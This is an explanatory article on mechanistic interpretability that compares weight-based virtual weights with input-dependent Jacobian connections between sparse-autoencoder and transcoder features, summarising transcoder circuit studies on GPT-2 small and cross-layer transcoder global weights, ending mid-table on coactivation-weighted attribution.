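# Weight-based and activation-based connections between features in different layers of a neural network

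## Features, layers and two ways to measure a connection

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network gets from its input to its output, in terms of parts that a person can understand. In research on language models, these parts are usually *features*. A feature is a learned direction in the model's internal activity, and its *activation* is a number that measures how strongly that direction is present at a given point in the text. One feature might be active on Polish surnames, another on talk about basketball. Researchers who have features for several layers can study how a feature in an early layer affects one in a later layer. A set of such connections that accounts for some behaviour of the model is called a *circuit*.

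There are two ways to measure a connection between features. A *virtual weight* is computed from the model's weights alone, without running the model. A *Jacobian connection* is a derivative, computed by running the model on one input, that measures how much the later feature would change if the earlier one changed slightly. Virtual weights are more appealing because they suggest that one could read a network like a computer program, a hope that *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a research note from Anthropic, calls ambitious. How well virtual weights can replace Jacobian connections depends mostly on what lies between the two features.

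### The residual stream and the layers around it

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them, so a token's vector at any depth is the sum of its starting value and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream* and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream through a matrix.

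Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head does two separable things. It computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that depends on the text and determines how much each token takes from itself and each earlier token. It also applies an OV (output–value) matrix, which is the same for every text and determines what the head copies and the direction in which it writes the result.

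An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the inputs of its neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. ReLU, the simplest common choice of nonlinear function, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Most models also normalize the vector each time a layer reads it, which brings it to a standard scale. Leaving normalization aside, one block of a typical transformer computes

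x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

where x is the residual stream at one token and the attention term also draws on the tokens before it.

### Encoders, decoders and sparse dictionaries

Single neurons make poor units of analysis, since a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network to find better units. The standard one is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). It takes an activation vector x from some place in the model and tries to rebuild it from a few entries in a long list of features. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, write it in two lines:

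z = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z holds the activations of all the features, x̂ is the rebuilt vector, and φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each feature has an *encoder vector*, which is a row of W_enc, and a *decoder vector*, which is a column of W_dec. The two vectors can point in different directions. The dot product of the encoder vector with x (multiply the entries pairwise and add up), plus a bias, gives the feature's *encoder score*, and φ turns this score into the feature's activation. The feature contributes its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, to x̂.

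Training has to make x̂ accurate while keeping most of z at zero, or the features would be no easier to interpret than the neurons. Early SAEs did this by penalizing the total size of the activations. The *TopK* rule instead keeps the k features with the largest encoder scores and sets the rest to zero. This sets the number of active features directly and removes the penalty, which also shrank every activation towards zero (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small research model, keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token (Li, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, 2026).

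A *transcoder* has the same two equations as an SAE but a different target. An SAE reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's *output*, so it serves as a wide, sparsely active replacement for the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train theirs to minimize the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP layer's output, plus a sparsity penalty. The different target matters for connections because, with one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, any connection between their features has to pass through the layer's neurons. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so their nonlinearity moves into the features themselves.

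### The general formula

Take an earlier feature s with decoder vector d and a later feature t with encoder vector e. Raise the activation of s by a small amount δ. The residual stream at that point changes by δd. The layers in between turn this change into some other change further up, and for a small enough δ that conversion is linear: a matrix J, the *Jacobian* of those layers, turns δd into δJd. The Jacobian is just the table of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate. Feature t then takes the dot product of its encoder vector with whatever arrives, and its score changes by δ times

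strength(s → t) = e · (J d)

Li writes the first-order connections between all pairs of features as a single matrix, W = EJD, where the rows of E are the later layer's encoder vectors and the columns of D are the earlier layer's decoder vectors.

Strictly, this is the derivative of t's encoder score. The derivative of t's activation is the same when t is active under ReLU or selected under TopK, and zero otherwise. A paper's choice between the two matters for features just short of becoming active, because their scores can change while their activations stay at zero.

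If only the residual stream lies between the two features, what s writes arrives unchanged, so J is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the dot product e · d. Both vectors are parameters that are fixed after training, so their product is fixed too. This product is the simplest form of virtual weight. Elhage and colleagues introduced virtual weights for whole layers, multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of another. They noted that this works for any two layers, however far apart, because each layer adds its output to what the stream already carries.

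In a real model, the direct path through the residual stream is only one of several routes from s to t, and s's effect on t along the others depends on the input.

Normalization distorts weight-based connections the least. Elhage and colleagues show that almost all of layer normalization is a fixed linear operation that can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The remaining step divides the vector by the spread of its entries, which changes from token to token. If an unrelated feature doubles the spread, every connection into t through that normalization halves. The connections keep their signs and order, so the inputs to t can still be ranked, but comparisons between paths that pass through different normalizations may not hold. s also affects the spread, but most circuit work ignores this by holding the scale at its observed value. For example, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat layer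 normalization as linear scaling when they trace features through image models in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*.

Attention changes more. If we hold the attention pattern at the values it takes on one input, a head becomes linear and multiplies what it copies by the OV matrix and by the attention weight between the two tokens. If e · (OV d) is 0.8 and the later token gives a quarter of its attention to the earlier one, the connection through this head is 0.2. If the attention weight is zero, so is the connection. There is still a fixed number here, but the input scales it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) expands the Jacobian this way, as a sum over all the paths from one point to the other. Each step along a path contributes either the identity, for staying in the residual stream, or an attention weight times an OV matrix,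 for passing through a head. Because the pattern is held fixed, the resulting numbers measure what a head moved, but we can't tell from them why it attended where it did, even when feature s was the reason.

MLP layers are the hard case because no fixed matrix can stand in for them. A ReLU neuron passes changes along when its input is positive and blocks them when it is negative, and the set of neurons that pass changes along varies from token to token. With smoother functions such as GeLU, the slope varies continuously, so the effect of a change still depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues argue for this reason against using SAEs to trace circuits through MLP layers. They point out that, by the chain rule, the derivative of the later feature contains the derivative of the MLP's output, so the whole connection depends on the input.

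### Strength and attribution

A strong connection from a feature that is absent contributes nothing. Circuit work therefore separates the *strength* of a connection, in units of t per unit of s, from its *attribution*, which is the strength multiplied by the activation of s on the input at hand:

attribution(s → t) = activation of s × strength(s → t)

The strength may be a virtual weight or a derivative. Either way, the attribution depends on the input because the activation does. A virtual weight is the same for every input, so when it is used as the strength, only the activation varies. Dunefsky and colleagues base their circuit-tracing method on this separation.

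Freezing all the nonlinear parts of a model at their values on one prompt makes the model linear around that prompt. A feature's encoder score is then exactly the sum of the attributions flowing into it, including those from the input tokens and from the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a model that takes both images and text. An *attribution graph* is a drawing of these contributions for one prompt, with active features as nodes and attributions as edges.

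Setting a feature's activation to zero is usually called *ablation*. If t is linear in s, the feature's attribution equals the effect of ablating it with the sign reversed, so ablating a feature that contributes 1.5 to t lowers t by 1.5. If t is not linear in s, the attribution only estimates the effect. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses separate notation for the two. It defines the true effect as the model's output with the activation set to zero minus the original output, and it approximates this difference with a gradient formula that doesn't need a separate run for every feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, identifies the formula as a first-order Taylor expansion and recommends treating features with large attributions as candidates to check by ablation.

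### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions. Feature A has the decoder vector (1, 0) and feature B has (0, 1), so if their activations are a and b, together they write the vector (a, b). A later feature T reads with the encoder vector (0.5, 1). There are no biases and no normalization.

With nothing in between, the virtual weight from A to T is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.5, and the one from B to T is 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. The score of T is 0.5a + b on every input. At (a, b) = (3, 1) it is 2.5, of which A contributes 1.5 and B contributes 1. So B has the stronger connection to T but the smaller attribution on this input. Removing A lowers the score by exactly 1.5.

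We can now put one neuron in between. It computes ReLU(a − b) and writes the result along (1, 0), and T reads only what the neuron writes. T's encoder vector multiplies the neuron's output by 0.5, so T's score is now 0.5 × ReLU(a − b). The vectors of A, B and T haven't changed, so their dot products are still 0.5 and 1, but these no longer describe how T behaves.

At (3, 1) the neuron is on, with an output of 2, and T has a score of 1. The Jacobian of the neuron turns a unit of A into (1, 0) and a unit of B into (−1, 0), so the derivative of T is 0.5 with respect to A and −0.5 with respect to B. Increasing B lowers T here, although the dot product of their vectors is positive. At (1, 3) the input to the neuron is −2, so the neuron is off and both derivatives are zero.

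| Activations (a, b) | Feature removed | Derivative of T | Predicted change in T | Actual change in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | A | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| (3, 1) | B | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| (1, 3) | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | B | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |

The prediction for removing A at (3, 1) is too large because the neuron switches off partway. As a falls from 3 to 1, T falls from 1 to 0 at the predicted rate. Below a = 1 the neuron is off and T stays at 0, but the prediction extends the slope at a = 3 all the way to a = 0. The last row shows a different error. At (1, 3), B keeps the neuron off, and removing B would turn it on. The derivative doesn't capture this because a *small* change in b has no effect at that point.

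At (3, 1), the attributions of 1.5 from A and −0.5 from B still sum to 1, the score of T. So attributions can sum exactly to a feature's score and still give a wrong prediction of what happens when one contributor is removed.

Transformers also keep the direct route, because an MLP layer adds its output to the stream instead of replacing it. If T reads the sum of the two routes, its score is 0.5a + b + 0.5 × ReLU(a − b). At (3, 1) the derivative with respect to A is 1.0, half of it along the stream and half through the neuron. At (1, 3) it is 0.5, all from the stream. The virtual weight is the constant part of the connection, and the neuron adds a part that varies with the input.

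Two papers can give different strengths for the same pair of features on the same input because they define the connection differently. Li differentiates the whole block between two layers and would report 1.0 at (3, 1). Ameisen and colleagues treat the outputs of the MLP layers as constants when they compute the direct connection between two features, which gives 0.5. Their graphs still include the influence that passes through an MLP layer, as a path of two or more steps through the transcoder features that stand in for that layer.

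### What each kind of connection supports

A virtual weight describes a connection that holds for every input, up to the normalization scale. In the example without the neuron, each unit of A adds 0.5 to the score of T, even on inputs nobody has tried. Computing virtual weights requires no data, and one matrix product gives them for every pair of features in two dictionaries. But a virtual weight covers only the route along the stream, and it doesn't show whether the two features are ever active on the same token. The second limitation is serious. Thousands or millions of features share a stream with far fewer dimensions, so few pairs can have a dot product of exactly zero, and some large virtual weights are *interference weights*, which are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does.

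A Jacobian connection describes how two features are connected on one input. Because it includes the attention patterns and neuron states that input produces, it is the better guide to what happened there, but it is little guide to other inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that this feature is an important cause of some later feature. We still can't tell from that sentence whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active when the later one is not. Averaging over many sentences is of limited help, since the average no longer describes the connection on any particular sentence. For example, when the neuron is the only route, the derivative from A to T averages 0.25 over the two inputs in the table but isn't 0.25 on either of them.

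Researchers can use both measures, since transcoders, as *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out, can support both graphs for single prompts and global maps drawn from the weights. But anyone comparing papers has to check which measure each one reports, because they use the same terms for different quantities. Elhage and colleagues coined "virtual weight" for a fixed product of weight matrices, and both *Circuit Insights* and the note on interference weights use it in that sense. Yang and colleagues use it for a local derivative, with a frozen Jacobian between the decoder and the encoder vector. Li uses it for the entries of EJD, which change with the input whenever J does. Ameisen and colleagues use it in one paper for the prompt-specific strengths in their attribution graphs and later for a number that stays the same across inputs. Both Ameisen and colleagues and Ding and colleagues also call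 the attribution an "edge weight", although it already includes the activation of the source feature.

The safest test is to check the definition for a Jacobian. If it has one that contains an attention pattern, a normalization scale or the slope of a neuron, the number is a Jacobian connection, whatever it is called.

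## Transcoder circuits in GPT-2 small

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted to trace circuits through MLP layers and get results that hold beyond a single prompt. The usual way to measure connections between SAE features on either side of an MLP layer was *input-times-gradient* attribution, which multiplies an activation by a derivative. Both factors depend on the input, so a result from one prompt may not hold for another.

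Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, a forum post that preceded their paper, that almost every neuron plays some part in a typical SAE feature. One therefore can't just list a few neurons and work out when each is on. An exact account of one connection would have to cover thousands of nonlinear functions at once.

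"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" (2024) mainly studies GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model was already old and weak by then, and researchers have since traced circuits in far larger ones. Most weight-based work on transcoders still builds on the factorization derived in the paper.

### Splitting the attribution in two

A transcoder has the same two equations as an SAE, but its target is the MLP layer's output. If z(x) stands for its feature activations on the input x and TC(x) for its output, training minimizes

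‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared error in imitating the layer. The second is the total size of the activations. A larger λ gives a sparser transcoder that imitates the layer less accurately.

A feature's ReLU comes after its encoder vector and before its decoder vector, so only the residual stream lies between one feature's decoder and a later feature's encoder.

The rest follows from the fact that a dot product distributes over a sum. An earlier transcoder adds the vector z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec to the stream, where the d's are its decoder vectors. A later feature t takes the dot product of its encoder vector e_t with everything in the stream. The earlier transcoder's share of t's score is therefore

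z₁(e_t · d₁) + z₂(e_t · d₂) + … + e_t · b_dec

and the part that comes from a single feature s is

attribution(s → t) = z_s(x) × (e_t · d_s)

The attribution is still input-times-gradient, but the gradient is now the virtual weight, which is constant, so only z_s depends on the input. In the forum post, Dunefsky and colleagues collect the virtual weights from all of a transcoder's features to t in one vector, W_decᵀe_t, which they call the *pullback* of t. Multiplying the pullback entry by entry with the transcoder's feature activations on a prompt gives every attribution from that transcoder to t.

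Suppose now that s is active on an earlier token than t, so that an attention head has to carry its effect across. With the head's OV matrix and the attention weight a(x) in between, the attribution becomes

attribution(s → t) = a(x) × z_s(x) × (e_t · W_OV d_s)

The last factor is again fixed, so we can calculate from the weights what a head would carry from s to t, but we have to run the model to see whether it carried anything.

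The same expression can also be used to trace contributions further back. The vector W_OVᵀe_t acts like the encoder vector of a new feature on the earlier token, so one can find which features contribute to it and repeat the process back to the input.

### How good the transcoders were

These virtual weights belong to the transcoders, so they describe GPT-2 only as far as the transcoders imitate it. Dunefsky and colleagues measured this with the model's loss, the average penalty for assigning low probability to the token that comes next. The original model had a loss of 3.59 on their sample of web text. Replacing all 12 MLP layers with transcoders raised it to 4.23, and replacing all but the first and last raised it to 4.06. These are substantial increases, and any circuit found this way leaves out whatever the transcoders failed to learn. SAEs have the same problem. On layer 8, transcoders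 gave about the same loss as SAEs at the same sparsity, which surprised the researchers because a transcoder has to learn the layer's computation as well as a sparse description of its output.

The features also have to be interpretable to people. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on a larger model, Pythia-410M, and found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. With samples this small, a difference of three could easily be due to chance. In GPT-2 small, they looked at 30 features of one layer 8 transcoder and found a pattern in all but one. Five of the 29 responded to a single token regardless of context, four to the forms of a single verb, and the other 20 to something more complex.

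*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) later found clearer evidence in favour of transcoders. In automated scoring, they were generally more interpretable than SAEs with the same number of features and the same reconstruction error. The paper also tested *skip transcoders*, which add a direct linear route from the layer's input to its output. On every model compared, skip transcoders were more interpretable than SAEs and increased the loss less. The extra route is a single fixed matrix, so connections through it don't depend on the input either.

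Interpretable features may not be the ones the model uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested this on a small language model that they built so that they would know which features it used. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, at most 8 of which are active on any token, and most of the neurons they examined had a clear meaning. They trained a transcoder and an SAE on one layer, with the same number of features and the same sparsity as the layer, and compared each neuron's output vector with the closest vector that each method had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE's decoder, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

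The transcoder clearly did better, but a cosine of 0.709 is still an angle of about 45 degrees. Since a virtual weight is a dot product of learned vectors, errors of this size can change it a lot. The test was also favourable because the right number of features was known, which is not the case for an ordinary model.

### From features to tokens

A pullback shows which earlier features can activate t. To relate t to tokens, Dunefsky and colleagues apply the same operation to the model's embedding matrix, which holds the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. They take the dot product of e_t with each of these vectors and call the resulting list of token scores the *de-embedding* of t. For one layer 0 feature, the highest-scoring tokens were pieces of surnames, such as "kowski", "chenko" and "owicz".

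De-embeddings capture only a token's direct effect on a feature, so they are most useful for features in layer 0, where the model has done little processing of the token. For a later feature, the researchers usually found the layer 0 features with the largest virtual weights to it and then de-embedded those, both of which can be done without a prompt.

In the forum post, Dunefsky and colleagues ran a small experiment to test how well virtual weights identify the connections that matter in practice. For one layer 5 feature, they ranked all the layer 0 features by virtual weight, then again by average attribution over a dataset. They did the same for a layer 8 feature and the layer 2 features. The table gives the share of features that appeared in both top lists.

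| Length of each list | Layer 0 to layer 5 feature | Layer 2 to layer 8 feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 30% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | 44% | 14% |

Two random lists of 50 would share less than 1% of their entries, so the weights carry real information, but they miss most of the important connections in the second case. Virtual weights don't account for how often a feature is active, so later methods reweight the connections by coactivation. The comparison covers only two later features, which is very few to generalize from.

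### Finding the important paths

For a single prompt, Dunefsky and colleagues use a greedy search. It starts from one feature on one token and works backwards:

1. Calculate the attribution to the starting feature from every earlier transcoder feature and attention head, on every token. Keep the k largest, which gives k paths with one step each.
2. Extend each path by the k largest contributors to its earliest node. This gives up to k² paths; keep the best k.
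3. Repeat until the paths are as long as desired, then merge them into a graph.

A node's attribution in the graph is the sum of its attributions over all the paths that contain it. The graph also includes extra nodes for the biases, the transcoders' errors and the dropped paths, so that the contributions to each node add up correctly.

A greedy search can go wrong because it never returns to a path it has dropped. If twenty weak paths together matter more than one strong path, the search may keep only the strong one. When the researchers studied a feature that responds mostly to the word "caught", they found that the search failed to capture the model's full behaviour.

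### Explaining a feature without seeing the text

Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. This makes it hard to judge a circuit method, because someone who already knows what a feature responds to will tend to see that in the circuit too. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore ran *blind case studies*, working out what a feature responds to before looking at any text. They could use de-embeddings and virtual weights freely. They could also run the model on prompts and see which features contributed to which, as long as this didn't directly reveal the tokens.

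The forum post's most detailed example is feature 355 of the layer 8 transcoder, which they chose only because it was the 300th working feature in the dictionary. From the inputs that activated it most, they took one where its activation was 11.91 on token 37, and ran the greedy search there.

On token 37 itself, two layer 0 features contributed strongly. Both had semicolons at the top of their de-embeddings, so the token was probably a semicolon. A layer 6 feature also contributed on this token, and the largest virtual weights into it came from the two semicolon features.

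The earlier tokens supplied the context. Token 36 contributed through a layer 0 feature whose de-embedding listed years such as 1973 and 1966, and token 31 contributed through a layer 0 feature for an opening parenthesis. On token 35, the search found another layer 6 feature. Its largest virtual weights came from two layer 0 features, one for Polish surnames and one for English surnames such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins", so it apparently represented surnames in general.

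An opening parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon suggest an academic citation, where semicolons separate references. A second input gave a similar pattern, with a slight contribution from a feature for tokens such as "Retrieved" and "Neuroscience". The researchers then looked at the text and confirmed that the strongest examples were semicolons in citations. Weaker examples included semicolons in other parenthetical phrases, which they had not predicted.

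The researchers interpreted the features almost entirely from virtual weights and de-embeddings, and could tell that a feature stood for surnames or years without reading any passages. But they had to run the model to find out which features to look at, on which tokens, and which ones attention had connected to the semicolon. With the weights alone, they would have had a long list of features that could activate feature 355 and little reason to pick out these few.

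The rules also had a loophole, because many layer 0 features in GPT-2 small respond to a single token. Anyone who sees which of these features are active on a prompt can de-embed them and reconstruct much of the text. The citation study used this information. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore also ran *restricted* studies, in which they could not use layer 0 activations on particular prompts. They could still see which features in later layers were active, but they had to trace those back to tokens through the weights.

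Their table of results lists nine blind studies, seven of them restricted, although the paper's text at one point counts six of eight. Five studies succeeded, two mostly succeeded and two failed. In one failed study, the feature responded to economic statistics, which the researchers did not guess before they saw the examples. These results are encouraging, particularly under the stricter rule. But the inventors of the method ran the studies and graded their own guesses, and a guess can count as correct even if it fits only a feature's strongest examples. Later researchers automated the task of describing features from weights, which allows much larger tests.

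### The greater-than circuit

Dunefsky and colleagues chose a behaviour that Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had already explained in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. Hanna and colleagues scored the model by subtracting the total probability of the invalid end years from that of the valid ones. A perfect score is 100%, and the model averaged 81.7%.

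They found the circuit by *path patching*, which replaces what one component sends along a chosen path with what it would have sent on a different prompt. In this case, the war in the other prompt begins in a year ending in 01. If the score drops, the path matters. Attention heads, including head 1 of layer 9, carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLP layers raise the probability of later years. When only this circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was still 72.7%.

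The MLP layers were harder to explain. Hanna and colleagues looked at the 3,072 neurons of MLP 10 and found that no single neuron computes greater-than. None could, because a neuron's activation only scales a fixed output direction, so the neuron always favours the same years, while the correct years depend on the start year. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of greater-than.

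A transcoder feature has the same limitation because it also writes in one direction, so the question is whether a few features perform the task better than a few neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues ran 100 prompts with different start years and selected the MLP 10 transcoder features whose activations varied the most. For each feature, they plotted two curves over the possible years. The first was the feature's de-embedding score through the attention head, which shows the start years that activate it. The second was its direct effect on the output, which shows the end years it makes more likely.

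They then kept only the top few features, or the top few neurons, and removed the rest. Recovering most of the model's performance took fewer features than neurons. However, performance did not improve steadily as features were added. The feature ranked 24th lowered the score because it worked against the correct answer. The researchers found this problem by running the ablation, and the two curves helped explain it afterwards.

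This study depended on running the model even more than the blind studies did. Path patching had already identified the layer and the head, and activations on the 100 prompts determined which features to examine. The weights showed what those features do once a start year reaches them, and this should also hold for other sentences that use the same head and layer. Hanna and colleagues give an example where this generality is a disadvantage: when a sentence gives 17YY as the year a war ended and GPT-2 has to predict the year it started, the same circuit is active and the model still predicts a later year. The fixed connection from start years to later years doesn't help predict when the model will use it wrongly.

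### A linear graph for each prompt

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) arrived at much the same factorization in parallel, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They also worked on GPT-2 small, with transcoders for the MLP layers and SAEs for the token embeddings and attention outputs. They call the fixed part of a connection *edge invariance*. If an earlier feature was the main reason a later feature became active on one prompt, it will probably activate that later feature again on another prompt, unless new features counteract it.

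With the attention pattern held fixed, every edge in their graph is linear. Effects over two or more edges can be nonlinear, because each intermediate feature has a ReLU and passes nothing on when it is inactive. Ge and colleagues correctly stress that the graph needs no linear approximation of the MLP layers, but the transcoders themselves only approximate those layers. Depending on the layer, they account for between 73% and 94% of the variance in the MLP's output.

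Ge and colleagues use *Hierarchical Attribution* to cut the graph down to a circuit. The standard method calculates every feature's total attribution to the output, then deletes the features below a threshold. It can keep a feature because of that feature's effect through another feature that gets deleted. For example, if a feature contributes 1 through a feature that is kept and 2 through one that is deleted, the standard method gives it a score of 3, although only 1 of that remains in the circuit. Hierarchical Attribution deletes features during the backward calculation, so it gives the feature a score of 1. On 20 prompts and across a range of circuit sizes, its circuits recovered more of the model's output than the standard method's did. Because the threshold is positive, the algorithm also deletes every feature that lowers the output, even if the effect is large.

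"Local" and "global" in the paper's title refer to where a circuit ends. A local circuit explains one feature inside the model, and a global circuit runs to the model's output. Neither word means that the circuit holds on all inputs.

One local circuit detects text inside square brackets. On strings such as "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", a layer 0 feature for opening brackets activates a layer 1 feature for bracketed text, mostly through a single attention head. A feature for closing brackets suppresses the layer 1 feature through the same head. On the 3, which follows the inner closing bracket, the opening-bracket feature contributes 314% of the layer 1 feature's final activation, and suppressing features cancel the excess.

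Ge and colleagues also partly explain attention, which Dunefsky and colleagues hold fixed. Before the model turns attention scores into attention weights, a head's score for two tokens is a sum over pairs of features, one on each token. Each pair contributes the product of the two activations and a number that depends only on the model's weights. This number is a kind of virtual weight for attention, measuring how strongly a feature on one token makes the head attend to a feature on another.

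One example applies the method to a sentence that contains "WebM" twice. At the second "Web", the model predicts "M" by copying it from the first occurrence. An attention head attends to the first "M" mainly because a feature for "Web" on the current token matches a feature on the "M" that indicates the previous token was "Web". A feature for "M" then supplies 35% of the activation of the feature that predicts "M".

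To study a circuit that reaches the output, they used the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary", and a second version with the first two names swapped. Earlier work on attention heads had treated the two versions alike. They do use the same heads, but different features. When "Mary" is the second name, the model identifies it through a feature for a name that follows "and". When "Mary" is the first name, the model uses a feature for a person who seems likely to be the main topic.

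This example also shows that a circuit from one prompt may cover little beyond that prompt. Every connection in the two circuits has a fixed part that can be calculated from the weights, but swapping two names changed which features were involved. Ge and colleagues needed a forward and a backward pass on each sentence to identify those features, and they acknowledge that their circuits might not generalize to other inputs.

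## Global weights in cross-layer transcoders

Dunefsky et al. and Ge et al. could calculate connection strengths from the weights, but they had to run prompts to find out which connections were worth looking at. Ameisen et al., a team at Anthropic, instead looked for *global weights*, a fixed set of connection strengths between features that describes how the network behaves on every input. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, and 18L, a small research model with 18 layers. The approach worked well for two-digit addition but much less well in general.

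### Features that write to several layers

An ordinary transcoder replaces one MLP layer. A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) replaces all of them together. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If a¹ holds the activations of the features that read at layer 1, a² those at layer 2, and so on, the CLT's estimate of the output of MLP layer ℓ is

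ŷ^ℓ = W^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

where each matrix W holds the decoder vectors from one layer to another. The activation function is JumpReLU, which leaves a score unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and turns it into zero otherwise.

In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so a model has to keep amplifying a feature for later layers to read it after normalization. Ordinary transcoders need a new feature for each round of amplification, while a CLT can use one feature for all of them. Ameisen and colleagues report that the average path from input to output has 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Their largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, with about 88 active on a typical token. When it replaced all the MLP layers, the model's top prediction stayed the same on half of the test prompts, after the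 researchers had removed the easy ones.

Suppose that feature s reads at layer 2 and feature t reads at layer 5. By the time t reads, s has written to the MLP outputs of layers 2, 3 and 4, and the residual stream has added these up. The virtual weight is therefore the dot product of t's encoder vector with the sum of the decoder vectors in between:

V(s → t) = e_t · (d_s² + d_s³ + d_s⁴)

The superscripts on d are layer numbers. The decoder vectors of s for layer 5 and later layers don't contribute to the weight, because t reads from the residual stream before MLP layer 5 writes to it.

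One source can have different virtual weights to two targets that have the same encoder vector but read at different layers. If s writes (1, 0) at layer 2, (0.5, 0) at layer 3 and (−1, 1) at layer 4, a target with the encoder vector (1, 0) has a virtual weight of 1.5 from s if it reads at layer 4, but 0.5 if it reads at layer 5, because the sum then includes the layer 4 write.

### Which paths the virtual weight covers

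On a given prompt, s can influence t through three kinds of path. On a *residual-direct* path, s writes to the residual stream and t reads from it on the same token. On an *attention-direct* path, one or more attention heads carry s's output, and t then reads it. An *indirect* path runs through other CLT features.

The virtual weight covers only the residual-direct path. Attention-direct paths also have a fixed part, but the attention pattern scales it differently on every prompt. An edge in an attribution graph is the sum of the residual-direct and attention-direct contributions.

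Leaving out attention is a serious restriction because it excludes every effect of one token on another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" by copying it from the earlier mention, and no residual-direct path connects the two places. In principle, one could calculate a separate set of global weights through every attention head, but these would not show which tokens each head attends to, or when, and they would miss effects that pass through several heads in sequence.

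### A feature for naming games

Even on the paths they cover, virtual weights can be hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights for a feature that makes 18L say the name of a game. A few of the connected features made sense, including another feature for naming games and one for ultimate frisbee. Many others were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

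The researchers blame interference weights. Two features that are never active together can still have a large positive weight between them, but that weight has no effect on what the network does. The researchers propose either studying only the features that are active in a narrow domain or adjusting the weights for coactivation.

### Adjusting for coactivation

If t is active on a token, the residual-direct contribution of s to its score is V × a_s, where a_s is the activation of s. If t is inactive, the contribution changes nothing further on, so we can count it as zero. Averaging over the tokens of a large text sample gives the *expected residual attribution*:

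ERA(s → t) = E[1(a_t > 0) × V × a_s] = V × E[1(a_t > 0) × a_s]

Here E is the average over tokens, and 1(a_t > 0) equals 1 when t is active and 0 when it isn't. V is constant, so we can take it out of the average, which leaves the virtual weight multiplied by a number that comes from data.

ERA counts a token on which t is barely active as much as one on which t is strongly active. Weak activations are often a poor guide to what a feature means, so Ameisen and colleagues replace the yes-or-no factor with the activation of t and divide by its average. They call the result *target-weighted expected residual attribution*:

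TWERA(s → t) = V × E[a_t × a_s] / E[a_t]

The fraction is the average activation of s, weighted by the activation of t on each token. Dividing by E[a_t] also removes the effect of t's rarity. Adding a million tokens on which t is inactive lowers ERA but does not change TWERA.

This example uses a sample of ten tokens and a target feature t with four possible source features. The token columns list activations, and all five features are inactive on tokens 9 and 10.

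| Feature | Virtual weight to t | Tokens 1–2 | Tokens 3–4 | Tokens 5–6 | Tokens 7–8 | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t (target) | – | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| P | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| R | 0.3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
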